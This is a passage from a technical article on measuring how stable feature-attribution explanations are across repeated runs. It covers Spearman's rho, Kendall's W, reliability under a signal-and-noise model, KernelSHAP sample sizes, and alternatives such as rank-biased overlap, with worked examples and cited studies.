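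Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, call averaging over pairs the most widely used approach. In a typical application, *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection for a Risk Prediction Model*, Cueto-López, García-Ordás and colleagues (2024) ranked 100 possible predictors of colorectal cancer seven times, each time on a random 70% of the data, which gives 21 pairs of rankings. The data change between runs in these studies, so their values of ρ are not a benchmark for an explainer rerun on a fixed model.

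Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2017), in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho*, found a simpler way to compute the average. For each item, take the sample variance of its rank over the R runs (dividing by R − 1). If there are no ties, then

mean pairwise ρ = 1 − (average rank variance)/V, where V = (n² − 1)/12

In the running example, food has ranks 1, 1 and 2, with a variance of 1/3. Service, price and noise also have a variance of 1/3, and location has none. The average variance is 0.267 and V is 2, so the result is 1 − 0.267/2 = 0.867, as before. With 100 runs, this method needs only one variance per item instead of 4,950 correlations, and the variances also show which items cause the instability.

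Nogueira and colleagues also stress that the result is an estimate. If the runs are independent, its expected value is the average ρ between two new runs, regardless of how many runs are used. For rankings in random order, the expected value is 0 for any number of items. The average for a particular set of R runs can be negative, but not below −1/(R − 1). For three runs, this limit is −0.5 rather than −1, because three rankings cannot all be the reverse of one another.

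### Kendall's W and rescaled values

Some studies report Kendall's W instead. To compute it, add up each item's ranks over the runs, and let S be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Without ties,

W = 12S / (R²n(n² − 1))

The totals for food, service, price, noise and location are 4, 5, 10, 11 and 15. Their mean is 9, so S = 25 + 16 + 1 + 4 + 36 = 82 and W = (12 × 82)/(9 × 120) = 0.911. The conversion is

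mean pairwise ρ = (RW − 1)/(R − 1)

which gives (3 × 0.911 − 1)/2 = 0.867. W is higher because it is equivalent to averaging over all R² pairs, including each run paired with itself. Here that means six comparisons averaging 0.867 and three equal to 1, and (6 × 0.867 + 3)/9 is 0.911. The self-comparisons matter less as R grows. A W of 0.5 corresponds to a mean ρ of 0.25 with three runs, but 0.47 with 20.

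Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescaled ρ to (ρ + 1)/2 so that they could average it with two measures that already ran from 0 to 1. A random order scores 0.5 on this scale, which adds about 0.17 to their combined score. With two runs, (ρ + 1)/2 equals Kendall's W.

| Figure | Runs A, B and C | Average for three random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise ρ | 0.867 | 0 |
| Kendall's W | 0.911 | 0.333 |
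| (Mean pairwise ρ + 1)/2 | 0.933 | 0.5 |

All three describe the same rankings, so it is important to check the formula before comparing figures from different papers.

### An interval for the average

Hwang and colleagues used five runs per case and point out that the resulting ten pairs are not independent observations. Each run takes part in four of them, so one unusual run can lower four values at once. If the values of ρ have variance σ², and two pairs that share a run have a correlation of c, then the variance of the average over P pairs is

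(σ²/P) · [1 + 2(R − 2)c]

The usual formula for independent observations gives only σ²/P. If c is 0.3, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the one this formula implies with five runs, and 3.4 times with 20. Adding runs still makes the estimate more precise, but by much less than if the pairs were independent.

Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they correlate the brain activity of every pair of people who watched the same film. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) recommends resampling people rather than pairs. For attribution scores, this means drawing R runs at random with replacement, recomputing the mean pairwise ρ, and repeating both steps several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. When a draw includes the same run more than once, pairs of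 identical copies have to be left out because their correlation is always 1.

Resampling runs with replacement does not work with very few runs. Three runs have 27 possible draws. Three of these repeat a single run, which leaves no pairs to compare, and the other 24 can only give 0.8, 0.867 or 0.9 in the running example. An alternative is to model the dependence between pairs directly. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* does this with a regression that has a separate random effect for each person in a pair, so that one person's low correlations with everybody else are not treated as 66 separate pieces of evidence.

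With many cases, what we should resample depends on the claim. To describe how an explainer behaves on reviews like those in the sample, we can resample the reviews and keep each one's average ρ intact. This is enough if every review had its own independent explainer seeds. But if the same five retrained models explained all 1,000 reviews, resampling only the reviews would give an interval that is much too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty from having only five models. We then need to resample the models too, applying each draw to all the reviews at once.

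### Correlating each run with the mean of the others

One can also compare each run with the average of the other runs. In the running example, the average ranks over B and C are 1.5 for food and service, 3.5 for price and noise, and 5 for location. Their correlation with the ranks in A is 0.949. The same calculation gives 0.872 for both B and C, so the average of the three correlations is 0.898, compared with 0.867 when comparing pairs of runs.

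The result is higher because averaging removes some of the noise from one side of the comparison. If each run consists of a shared pattern plus independent noise, and ρ̄ is the mean pairwise correlation, the correlation with the mean of the others is roughly

ρ̄ / √(ρ̄ + (1 − ρ̄)/(R − 1))

As R grows, this figure approaches √ρ̄. In an example from Nastase and colleagues, a pairwise value of 0.5 becomes about 0.71. With only three runs it would be about 0.58, so the figure rises with the number of runs even if the runs are no more alike.

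The main advantage of comparing each run with the mean ranking is that it takes less computation, since 100 runs need 100 correlations instead of 4,950. However, averaging discards information, which is why *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* uses all pairs. Suppose five of ten runs give one order and the other five give a second, unrelated order. The mean pairwise ρ is 0.44. A table of all the pairs shows two groups of runs with perfect agreement within each group, while the mean ranking matches neither order.

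If the published ranking is an average of K runs, the correlation between two such averages is roughly Kρ̄/(1 + (K − 1)ρ̄), which is about 0.87 for ten runs with a ρ̄ of 0.4. Nogueira and colleagues instead define the stability of an averaged ranking as 1 − (1 − ρ̄)/K, which would give 0.94 for the same runs. But their formula also gives 0.9 for an average of ten random orders, even though the correlation between two such averages would be about 0. The value is high because averaged random ranks all fall near the middle and hardly vary.

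### One hundred equally accurate models

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, used the correlation with the mean to study model randomness. They trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to distinguish news reports from opinion pieces, changing only the seed. They kept the 100 most accurate models, and the best and worst of these did not differ significantly in accuracy. They explained only texts that all 100 models classified the same way. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network to give each word a score. This method is deterministic, so any disagreement between explanations came from training.

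Earlier work had used a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance, across words, of the mean explanation. The noise is the variance of each word's score across models, averaged over the words. Bogaert and colleagues constructed cases by hand in which this ratio and the correlation disagree. The following numbers illustrate the same idea:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
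| Model 1 | .5 | .4 | .3 | .2 |
| Model 2 | .3 | .2 | .1 | 0 |
| Model 1 after the swap | .5 | .2 | .3 | 0 |
| Model 2 after the swap | .3 | .4 | .1 | .2 |

The swap exchanges the two models' scores for words 2 and 4. Every word keeps the same mean and the same gap between models, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not change. But Pearson's r between the models falls from 1 to 0.12, and ρ falls from 1 to 0. If we instead start from the first two rows and add another 0.1 to all of model 1's scores, the noise increases and the ratio falls, while both correlations remain at 1.

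Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend correlation for comparing texts, models and settings, and box plots of each word's scores for studying a single text. The plots show changes in the scores themselves, which correlation misses, and show which words are responsible.

A model should not contribute to the mean that it is compared with. After the swap, the two models in the table have correlations of 0.87 and 0.60 with their joint mean, although they barely correlate with each other. Bogaert and colleagues avoided this by computing the mean from 90 models, correlating each of the other ten with it, and rotating until every model had a value. For the interval, they applied the Fisher transformation, F = arctanh(r), which makes the distribution of correlations closer to normal. With F̄ as the mean of the transformed values, σ̂ as their standard deviation and m as the number of models, the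 interval is

tanh(F̄ − 2σ̂/√m) to tanh(F̄ + 2σ̂/√m)

They describe this as a 96% interval. For example, if the average corresponds to r = 0.70 and σ̂ is 0.3, 100 models give an interval from 0.67 to 0.73. The interval describes the uncertainty of the average, so a single model can fall well outside it. It is also approximate, because the means the models are compared with share most of their members.

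Explanations were more stable when training changed only the final classification layer than when it changed the whole network. For one 51-word text, Bogaert and colleagues kept only the seven highest-scoring words of each explanation. Across the 100 models with a retrained final layer, these included just ten different words, while across the fully retrained models they included most of the words in the text.

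A follow-up by Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested what affects this stability. They created ten-word sentences in which the name "John" marked one class and "James" the other. The explanations were almost perfectly stable, and shuffling the words reduced stability only slightly. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, the average correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, compared with about 0 for random explanations. The remaining agreement may partly reflect position, since words at the beginning and end of the sentence tended to score higher.

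The largest difference was between two real tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary of the abstracts distinguishes the classes more clearly. But the texts also differed in language and length, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### From Pearson's r to ranks

Both studies used Pearson's r on the scores, so their results can't be converted directly into ρ. Suppose every model gives "John" nearly all the credit and puts the other nine words in a random order with tiny scores. Pearson's r will be close to 1. The rank of "John" has a variance of 0, and the rank of each other word has a variance of 6.67. The average variance over the ten words is 6 and V is 8.25, so the mean pairwise ρ is 1 − 6/8.25 = 0.27.

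Comparing each run with the others still applies. The other runs' ranks can be averaged, as in the running example, or their scores can be averaged and the averages ranked. Averaging ranks prevents a run with unusually large scores from dominating the mean.

The Fisher interval is less suitable when there are few items. With five concepts, two runs often produce the same order, which gives a ρ of exactly 1, where arctanh is infinite. Even when all the values are finite, the transformation changes the average (from 0.867 to 0.874 in the running example), so it no longer matches the formulas for rank variance and Kendall's W. For a short list of concepts, it is simpler to take the plain average and resample the runs.

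## What high and low values mean

The agreement between repeated runs depends on how much each score varies from run to run and on how far apart the items' scores are. To express this as a formula, suppose that each score is the sum of an underlying value, which is the same in every run, and noise, which is new each time. An item's underlying value is its average score over a very large number of runs.

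Write t for an item's underlying value, and x = t + e₁ and y = t + e₂ for its scores in two runs. Let σ_t² be the variance of the underlying values across items and σ_e² the variance of the noise. The covariance between the runs is

Cov(x, y) = Var(t) + Cov(t, e₂) + Cov(e₁, t) + Cov(e₁, e₂) = σ_t²

because the last three terms are zero when the noise is unrelated to the underlying values and to the noise in the other run. The scores in each run have variance σ_t² + σ_e², so with many items the expected Pearson's r is

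r = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²)

r is the share of the variance in one run's scores that comes from lasting differences between items. Psychologists call this share the reliability of a test, an idea that goes back to Charles Spearman's work in 1904. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) derives it for two brain scans of a person's response to the same stimulus, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) applies the same model to attribution scores.

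The expected ρ also depends on the shape of the distributions. If the underlying values and the noise are both normal, and there are many items, it is

ρ = (6/π) · arcsin(r/2)

*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives this formula and an exact version for any number of items, which has a lower expected ρ for short lists. For long lists, r and ρ never differ by more than about 0.02, and SAS's *Weak or strong?* (2023) shows that the two curves are almost indistinguishable on a graph.

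The formulas rest on these assumptions:

- The underlying values are the same in both runs. This fails if, for example, a company updates the model between them.
- The noise is unrelated to the underlying values, and independent between runs. This fails if the runs share some of their random samples.
- The noise has the same variance in both runs. This fails if one run uses a larger sample.
- For ρ, the noise also has the same variance for every item, and both distributions are normal. Pearson's r only needs the average noise variance over the items.

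If the underlying values have a standard deviation of 0.10 across concepts and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, r is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.80, and ρ is about 0.79. If the underlying values have a standard deviation of only 0.03, the same noise gives an r of 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0025), or about 0.26, and a ρ of about 0.25.

### A noisy method or nearly equal items

A low value can therefore mean that the method is noisy or that the items are nearly equal in importance. The last two rows of this table have the same ρ for different reasons:

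| Spread of underlying values | Noise | Expected r | Expected ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The method is exactly as precise in the middle row as in the top row, but the middle row's concepts matter about equally, which may be all a reader needs to know. In the bottom row, the concepts differ a good deal in importance, but the method is too noisy to show it.

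Reporting the two standard deviations separately, in the units of the scores, shows which case applies. Each item's variance over the R runs, averaged over the items, estimates the noise variance. The variance of the items' mean scores, minus the noise variance divided by R, estimates the variance of the underlying values. The subtraction is needed because the means still contain some noise, and its result can be negative when the items are nearly equal. *AVID* (2026), a brain-imaging dataset, sets negative estimates from a similar subtraction to zero.

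In the running example, the five concepts' scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.032 across runs A, B and C and an underlying spread of about 0.150, so r is about 0.96. If the scores are changes in predicted probability, a typical score moves by about three percentage points between runs, and readers can judge whether that matters. The mean pairwise ρ is lower, at 0.867, because food and service have similar scores, as do price and noise, even though the overall spread is large.

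The covariance between runs also estimates the spread, because the noise drops out of it, as derived above. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) uses this method for heart ultrasound videos. It measures how much a model's output depends on a region by replacing the region with random content. Each video gets two independent batches of three replacements, and the covariance between the batch means estimates how much this dependence really varies across videos.

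Some studies report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance due to stable differences between items. Under the simple model it equals r, so it has the same ambiguity. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports it for scores of how well text descriptions fit a language model's internal features. The paper also estimates how much variance comes from each source, such as the text sample or the prompt wording. These separate estimates are more useful for deciding what to fix.

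Because ρ depends on how spread out the effects are, it also depends on which items are chosen. Adding a few concepts with very large or very small effects to a list of concepts with nearly equal effects raises the expected correlation, even though the method is no more precise. Comparing the ρ of two methods is therefore only fair if both score the same items on the same cases.

### When most scores are close to zero

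Attribution scores are often far from normally distributed, and a few large scores among many tiny ones can leave ρ well below r, as in the example with "John". *Surrogate Fidelity* has an example from real models. It tests whether explanations of openly available language models can stand in for explanations of commercial ones. It removes one segment of a prompt at a time, usually a sentence, and measures the change in the model's preference between the answers "true" and "false". To measure the noise, it repeats the whole procedure five times for each of 11 models, on 3,270 prompts with 27,516 segments.

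The method involves no sampling, and the five models the researchers ran themselves gave identical scores every time. The noise came from models run on other companies' servers. For GPT-4o, the average r between runs was 0.953, which the formula for normally distributed data would convert to a ρ of 0.95, but the actual ρ was 0.869. For GPT-4.1, r was 0.958 and ρ was 0.858. *Surrogate Fidelity* attributes the gap to the many segments with almost no effect, whose order changes from run to run.

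The assumption that the underlying values stay constant also failed for one hosted model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical scores in all five repeats, but those scores had a correlation of only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier. The model behind the service had apparently changed, which five reruns in one afternoon would not have revealed.

Spearman's ρ can also be higher than Pearson's r. If a sampling accident occasionally gives one item an extreme score, r can fall sharply while ρ barely changes. A scatter plot of one run against another will usually show which case applies.

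### What averaging runs achieves

Averaging the scores from K independent runs leaves the underlying values alone and divides the noise variance by K. The expected correlation between two such averages is

r_K = σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²/K) = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

The formula given earlier for averaged rankings is called the Spearman–Brown formula because Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910, to predict how lengthening a test would affect its reliability. If r is 0.80 for single runs, averaging four runs raises it to 3.2/3.4, or about 0.94. In the example with nearly equal concepts, where r starts at 0.26, averaging four runs raises it only to 0.59.

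Solving for K gives the number of runs needed to reach a target r*:

K = r*(1 − r) / (r(1 − r*))

Raising r from 0.26 to 0.94 takes about 44 runs. This number depends only on r, so it is the same whether r is low because of noise or because the concepts are nearly equal. Checking how much the concepts differ before doing the runs is worthwhile, because a precise ranking is of little use if the differences are too small to matter.

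Averaging removes only noise that is independent between runs. If every run uses the same 100 background examples, any error from those examples is the same each time, so it becomes part of the underlying value. Both r and ρ can then be close to 1 even though the scores would change with a new background set. For the same reason, we can't use either figure to tell whether the underlying values describe the model correctly.

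Under the same model, noise also limits how well a run's scores can agree with any other scores. A single run's correlation with the average of very many runs is about √r, or 0.51 if r is 0.26, and no other set of noise-free scores can be expected to correlate more strongly with that run. Two attribution methods may therefore appear to disagree just because one of them used too few samples.

*Surrogate Fidelity* used run-to-run correlations to check how much of the disagreement between models was due to noise. The squared correlation between two models' scores is not expected to exceed the product of their run-to-run correlations. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, this limit is 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913. The median squared correlation over all 55 pairs of models was 0.451. Dividing each pair's value by its limit raised the median only to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement.

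### Sampled Shapley values for text

The KernelSHAP experiment on restaurant reviews, from the first section, shows how low ρ can be at ordinary sample sizes. Yang and colleagues first published it in May 2023. They explained the predictions of classifiers based on BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on 500 texts from each of two datasets. These were Yelp reviews and MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Yang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on each text with five random seeds, and the table gives the mean ρ between pairs of runs.

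| Samples per text | ρ on Yelp | Seconds per review | ρ on MNLI | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 33 | 0.52 | 20 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 123 | 0.76 | 89 |

The paper's text gives a ρ of "only 0.16" for 25 to 200 samples, but that is the Yelp figure for 200. The rankings were almost unrelated with 25 samples, and even with 200, two runs on the same review shared only about one of their top five tokens. Earlier studies had typically used 25, 200 or 2,000 samples, so some published explanations of long texts were probably mostly noise.

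Yang and colleagues aimed for a ρ above 0.40 and concluded that this usually takes thousands of model evaluations per text. On Yelp, 2,000 samples took about 33 seconds per text and gave a ρ of 0.37, slightly below the target. On MNLI, where texts are shorter, 2,000 samples were more than enough. Stability generally fell as texts got longer, with a clear drop by 20 tokens.

The improvement was slower than the simple model predicts. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, ten times as many samples should help as much as averaging ten runs. Starting from a ρ of 0.16, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts about 0.65 for Yelp with 2,000 samples, but the actual figure was 0.37. From 2,000 to 8,000, it predicts 0.70, and the actual figure was 0.63. One likely reason is that most tokens in a review have very small effects, so their order takes far more samples to settle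 than the order of the few important ones. The averages also combine short texts, where ρ rises early, with long ones, where it rises late. An estimate of the required sample size based on one small pilot run is therefore likely to be too low.

Yang and colleagues also found that a small mean squared error between two runs did not guarantee similar rankings. With 25 samples on Yelp, the error rounded to 0.00 while ρ was 0.04. This fits the simple model, in which the expected squared difference between two runs is 2σ_e² and so depends only on the noise, not on how spread out the scores are. If the scores are all nearly the same, even tiny noise can scramble their order.

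Another estimator, which samples random orders of the tokens and adds the tokens back one at a time, did better on Yelp. With 25 orders, it reached a ρ of 0.84 in 184 seconds per review. Each order needs roughly one model evaluation per token, so 25 orders take about 5,000 evaluations for a 200-token review and are not comparable with the sample sizes in the table. On MNLI, the estimator had no advantage, with a ρ of 0.75 in 128 seconds.

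To reduce computation time, Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the scores directly, using the 25-order method's results as training data. It takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and always gives the same scores for the same text, so its ρ across reruns is 1. But some of the randomness has moved into training. When they retrained the model on the same data with a new random initialisation, ρ between the old and new scores was about 0.77. Its agreement with the reference scores was lower still, at 0.61 for Yelp and 0.42 for MNLI.

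Later work has continued in both directions. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains this kind of predictor on noisy estimates, so preparing the training data takes less compute. Other work, including that of Fumagalli and colleagues and *ShapleyOG* (2026), develops new sampling estimators. The original experiment also appears as a chapter of Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), so that chapter is not a replication.

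Small samples remain common because each evaluation of a large model takes a lot of compute. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect language models, with 200 samples for each of 285 questions, which it calls a "practical compromise". This is reasonable for finding adjectives with large effects across many questions, since much of the noise cancels. But the results for KernelSHAP on Yelp and MNLI suggest that a ranking for any single question would be much less reliable.

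High values occur in practice. *ShapLoRA* (2026) uses random masking to score the importance of small trainable components added to a language model. Across three seeds, the pairwise values of ρ were 0.99, 0.99 and 0.96. Under the normal model, their average of 0.98 means the noise has a standard deviation about one seventh of the spread in the scores.

### Where "moderate" and "strong" come from

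Yang and colleagues chose 0.40 as their target because it "indicates moderate correlation", citing Akoglu (2018), in *User's guide to correlation coefficients*. But Akoglu's guide lists three naming schemes, which disagree:

| Correlation | Psychology | Politics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Moderate | Strong | Fair |
| 0.7 | Strong | Very strong | Moderate |

Akoglu concludes that there are no absolute rules and advises authors to report the number itself. Another widely cited scheme, by Schober and colleagues, labels 0.40 to 0.69 "moderate" and 0.70 to 0.89 "strong". A reader's comment on the SAS article notes that Schober and colleagues themselves call such cut-offs "arbitrary and inconsistent". Authors often acknowledge this problem but use the labels anyway. For example, *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues,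 2025) states that no strict threshold exists, then calls 0.3 to 0.7 moderate and anything higher strong.

A more basic problem is that these labels are mostly for correlations between different quantities. Akoglu gives the example of a 0.31 correlation between age and diastolic blood pressure. Nobody expects age to determine blood pressure, so 0.31 may well be worth knowing about. *Concurrent and Convergent Validity of the Simple Lifestyle Indicator Questionnaire* cites a review in which a third of published correlations were below 0.2 and only a third were above 0.3. By that standard, 0.4 is high. But two runs of an attribution method are supposed to measure the same thing, so a correlation of 0.4 between them is low, as it would be between repeat readings from a bathroom scale.

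Psychological testing is a closer comparison because reliability there is also a correlation between repeated measurements. A common recommendation is a reliability of about 0.8 for research and at least 0.9 for important decisions about individuals. These figures are also conventions, but they show how much the standard changes when the correlation is between repeated measurements of the same thing. *XU-RS* requires a median ρ of 0.90 for its six prompt sections, in line with the stricter recommendation.

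It is more informative to translate ρ into practical consequences. Under the normal model, the probability that two runs put a randomly chosen pair of items in opposite orders is arccos(r)/π. This follows from a standard result for two correlated normal variables, because the pair's score differences in the two runs also have correlation r. The table converts each ρ to r first, and also shows how many runs one would have to average to reach a ρ of 0.9:

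| ρ | Noise as a multiple of the spread | Pairs in opposite orders | Runs to average for ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.2 | 45% | 50 |
| 0.40 | 1.2 | 36% | 14 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 14% | 1 |

If two rankings were unrelated, 50% of pairs would be in opposite orders. At a "moderate" ρ of 0.40 the figure is still 36%, and at a "strong" 0.70 it is one pair in four. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. A biologist who wants to divide 2,000 genes into broadly important and unimportant ones may be satisfied with 0.70, since most of the swaps will be between genes with similar scores. But a ρ of 0.70 does little to support a claim that price mattered more than noise in one review, and the scores of those two concepts are better evidence than any overall figure.

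The table applies to long lists of concepts. With only a few concepts, ρ varies so much by chance that a single value of 0.70 is weak evidence about how stable the explanations are.

### Values near zero and below

A ρ near 0 means that the order in one run is almost no help in predicting the order in another. The items may still be important, since all of them could have large scores that are nearly equal, or large scores with even larger noise. The runs may also agree on one or two top items.

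Averaging over pairs can also hide a pattern, as with the ten runs that split into two groups. If the second group's order were the exact reverse of the first's, 20 pairs would have a ρ of 1 and 25 would have a ρ of −1. The average would be −0.11, which could be mistaken for noise.

Under the simple model, the expected correlation cannot be negative, because σ_t² cannot be negative. Individual pairs of runs can still have a negative ρ by chance. With 101 items in random order, ρ has a standard deviation of 0.10, so a value of −0.1 is unremarkable but −0.5 would be very unlikely. A clearly negative ρ on a long list of items therefore probably means that one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

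When ρ is strongly negative, the first thing to check for is a coding error. One run might rank from high to low and the other from low to high. With a two-class model, one run might instead explain the probability of a favourable rating and the other the probability of an unfavourable one. Every score then changes sign, so without noise, ρ computed from signed scores is −1.

Runs can also produce opposite errors because of how they divide the data. Suppose two runs split a fixed pool of examples in half, and each item's score is an average over the examples. If one half overstates the importance of price relative to the whole pool, the other half must understate it by the same amount. The covariance between the runs is then σ_t² − σ_e², where t is now the score from the whole pool. With a spread of 0.03 and noise of 0.05, the expected r is about −0.47, even though neither run is worse than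 an ordinary one. Drawing each run's examples independently removes this effect.

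## Near-equal scores, the top of the ranking and other measures

Spearman's ρ gives every position in a ranking the same weight. If two runs differ only in the order of two neighbouring concepts, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/(n(n² − 1)), wherever in the list the swap occurs. Runs B and C therefore both have a ρ of 0.9 with run A, although B swaps two minor concepts and C swaps the two leading ones. Someone who only wants the main reason for the prediction gets the same answer from A and B but a different one from C.

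Pearson's r does separate the two cases. It is about 0.99 between runs A and B but about 0.92 between runs A and C, because food's score fell by 0.12 in run C, while no score moved by more than 0.03 in run B.

The size of the gap between two scores matters as well as their position in the ranking. Averaged over the three runs, price scores 0.107 and noise 0.103. They are a near-tie, meaning that the difference between their underlying scores is small compared with the variation between runs. The order of such a pair can differ between two runs almost half the time. Food and service may also be a near-tie, since their averages are 0.37 and 0.33 and food's score has a standard deviation of 0.06 between runs. If so, the right conclusion from run C is that they matter about equally, not that the explanation has changed.

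### Long tails of near-zero scores

Most words in a long review have almost no effect on the prediction, so a long list of items usually contains a large group of near-ties around zero. Suppose that t neighbouring items in a ranking of n come out in random order in every run, while all the others keep their places. Each of the t items then has a rank variance of (t² − 1)/12, and the others have none. Putting this into the rank-variance formula for mean pairwise ρ gives an expected value of

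ρ = 1 − t(t² − 1)/(n(n² − 1))

For long lists, this is close to 1 − (t/n)³. With 20 items, the values are:

| Items that keep their places | Items in random order | Expected ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.14 |

If the three fixed items are the top three, a reader who looks only at those would find the explanation perfectly stable, even though ρ is 0.39. The formula does not depend on where the random block falls in the ranking, so ρ would still be 0.88 if the ten most important items came out in random order and the ten least important never moved.

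The formula helps to interpret the repeated GPT-4o runs in *Surrogate Fidelity*, where r averaged 0.953 and ρ only 0.869. It gives this ρ if about half of the prompt segments are in random order among themselves and the rest are in perfect order. The real pattern is certainly less tidy, but the calculation shows how much disorder among unimportant segments is compatible with a ρ of 0.869. These scores are signed, so the near-zero segments are in the middle of the ranking, between the strongly positive and strongly negative ones.

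A long tail lowers ρ only if the noise is large enough to reorder it. For three Llama models given the same prompts on other companies' servers, ρ between runs was 0.98 to 0.99. The figures for the GPT models also leave out some segments, because the servers did not always return a probability for both answers. In the worst case, this removed 9% of segments for GPT-4o and 27% for GPT-4.1. The missing segments are those where the model was most confident, and the repeatability of their scores is unknown.

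The tail also affects comparisons between different models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the median squared correlation between models was 0.451, which corresponds to an r of about 0.67, but the median ρ was only 0.39. Computing ρ within each prompt and averaging gave 0.41, so pooling the prompts did not cause the low value.

Researchers can drop the tail before ranking, but they then have to rank the same items in both runs. It is best to choose those items in advance or from separate runs, because choosing them from one of the two runs favours items that happened to score high in that run.

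### What the other measures count

Kendall's τ compares the items two at a time. It is the number of pairs that two runs put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Runs A and B disagree about one pair out of ten, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. It is also 0.8 between A and C, so τ, like ρ, does not show where in the ranking two runs disagree.

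ρ is more sensitive than τ to one item moving a long way, because it squares each item's change of rank. If location jumps from last place to first and the other four concepts each move down one, four pairs change order, τ is 0.2 and ρ is 0. If the top three concepts reverse their order and the bottom two swap, four pairs also change order and τ is still 0.2, but ρ is 0.5. τ is also usually closer to zero than ρ. Under the normal signal-and-noise model of the previous section, a ρ of 0.70 corresponds to a τ of about 0.50, so a cut-off for one does not apply to the other.

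Top-k Jaccard overlap, used earlier for lists of 64 concepts, is the number of items in both top-k lists divided by the number in either. For k = 1, it is 1 between A and B and 0 between A and C. For k = 3, A and B share food and service but have different third concepts, so their overlap is 2/4 = 0.5, while A and C have the same three concepts and an overlap of 1. A swap changes the overlap only if it crosses the cut-off, and then it counts in full, even if the two items are nearly tied.

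Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, avoids a single cut-off. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and share only some items. Let A_ℓ be the share of the first ℓ items that two rankings have in common. For two complete rankings of the same n items,

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pˡ⁻¹ A_ℓ + pⁿ

where the sum runs over every depth ℓ from 1 to n, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller p puts more weight on the top. With five concepts and p = 0.8, the weights for depths 1 to 5 are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082. Runs A and C differ only at depth 1, where they have nothing in common, so their RBO is 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. Runs A and B differ only at depth 3, where they share two of three concepts, and their RBO is 1 − 0.128/3 = 0.96.

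An RBO of 0.80 indicates less agreement than it seems to. Two random orders of five concepts average 0.67 with this p, and even a complete reversal scores 0.53, because the two full lists contain the same concepts. Ties are also a problem for attribution methods that set most scores to exactly zero. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) calls the existing treatment of ties "superficial and incomplete".

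Euclidean distance compares the two runs' scores directly, without ranking them. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two runs' scores, in the same units as the scores. It is zero when the scores are identical and has no upper limit.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.90 | 0.90 | How similar are the two complete orders? |
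| Kendall's τ | 0.80 | 0.80 | How often do the runs agree about which of two items matters more? |
| Pearson's r | 0.99 | 0.92 | Do the scores follow the same linear pattern? |
| Top-1 Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0 | Is the leading item the same? |
| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 0.50 | 1 | Are the same three items at the top? |
| RBO, p = 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.80 | How similar are the orders, with more weight on the top? |
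| Euclidean distance | 0.044 | 0.132 | How far did the scores move? |

Someone choosing three reasons for a letter to a loan applicant needs the top-3 overlap, and would conclude that run B is the one that differs from run A. Someone reporting only the leading concept would conclude that run C is the one that differs.

### Five SHAP runs for every case

Hwang and colleagues, whose comparison of model and explainer seeds came up earlier, applied several of these measures to the same SHAP reruns. They used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people in Virginia, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). They trained five models on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (a boosted-tree model) and two neural networks, including FT-Transformer (a transformer for tables).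 For the results below, they kept the trained model fixed and explained every case in a held-out fifth of the data with five explainer seeds and 100 background examples per run.

They measured disagreement by Euclidean distance, top-3 Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap) and 1 minus RBO. To judge whether a distance was large, they simulated two kinds of random variation:

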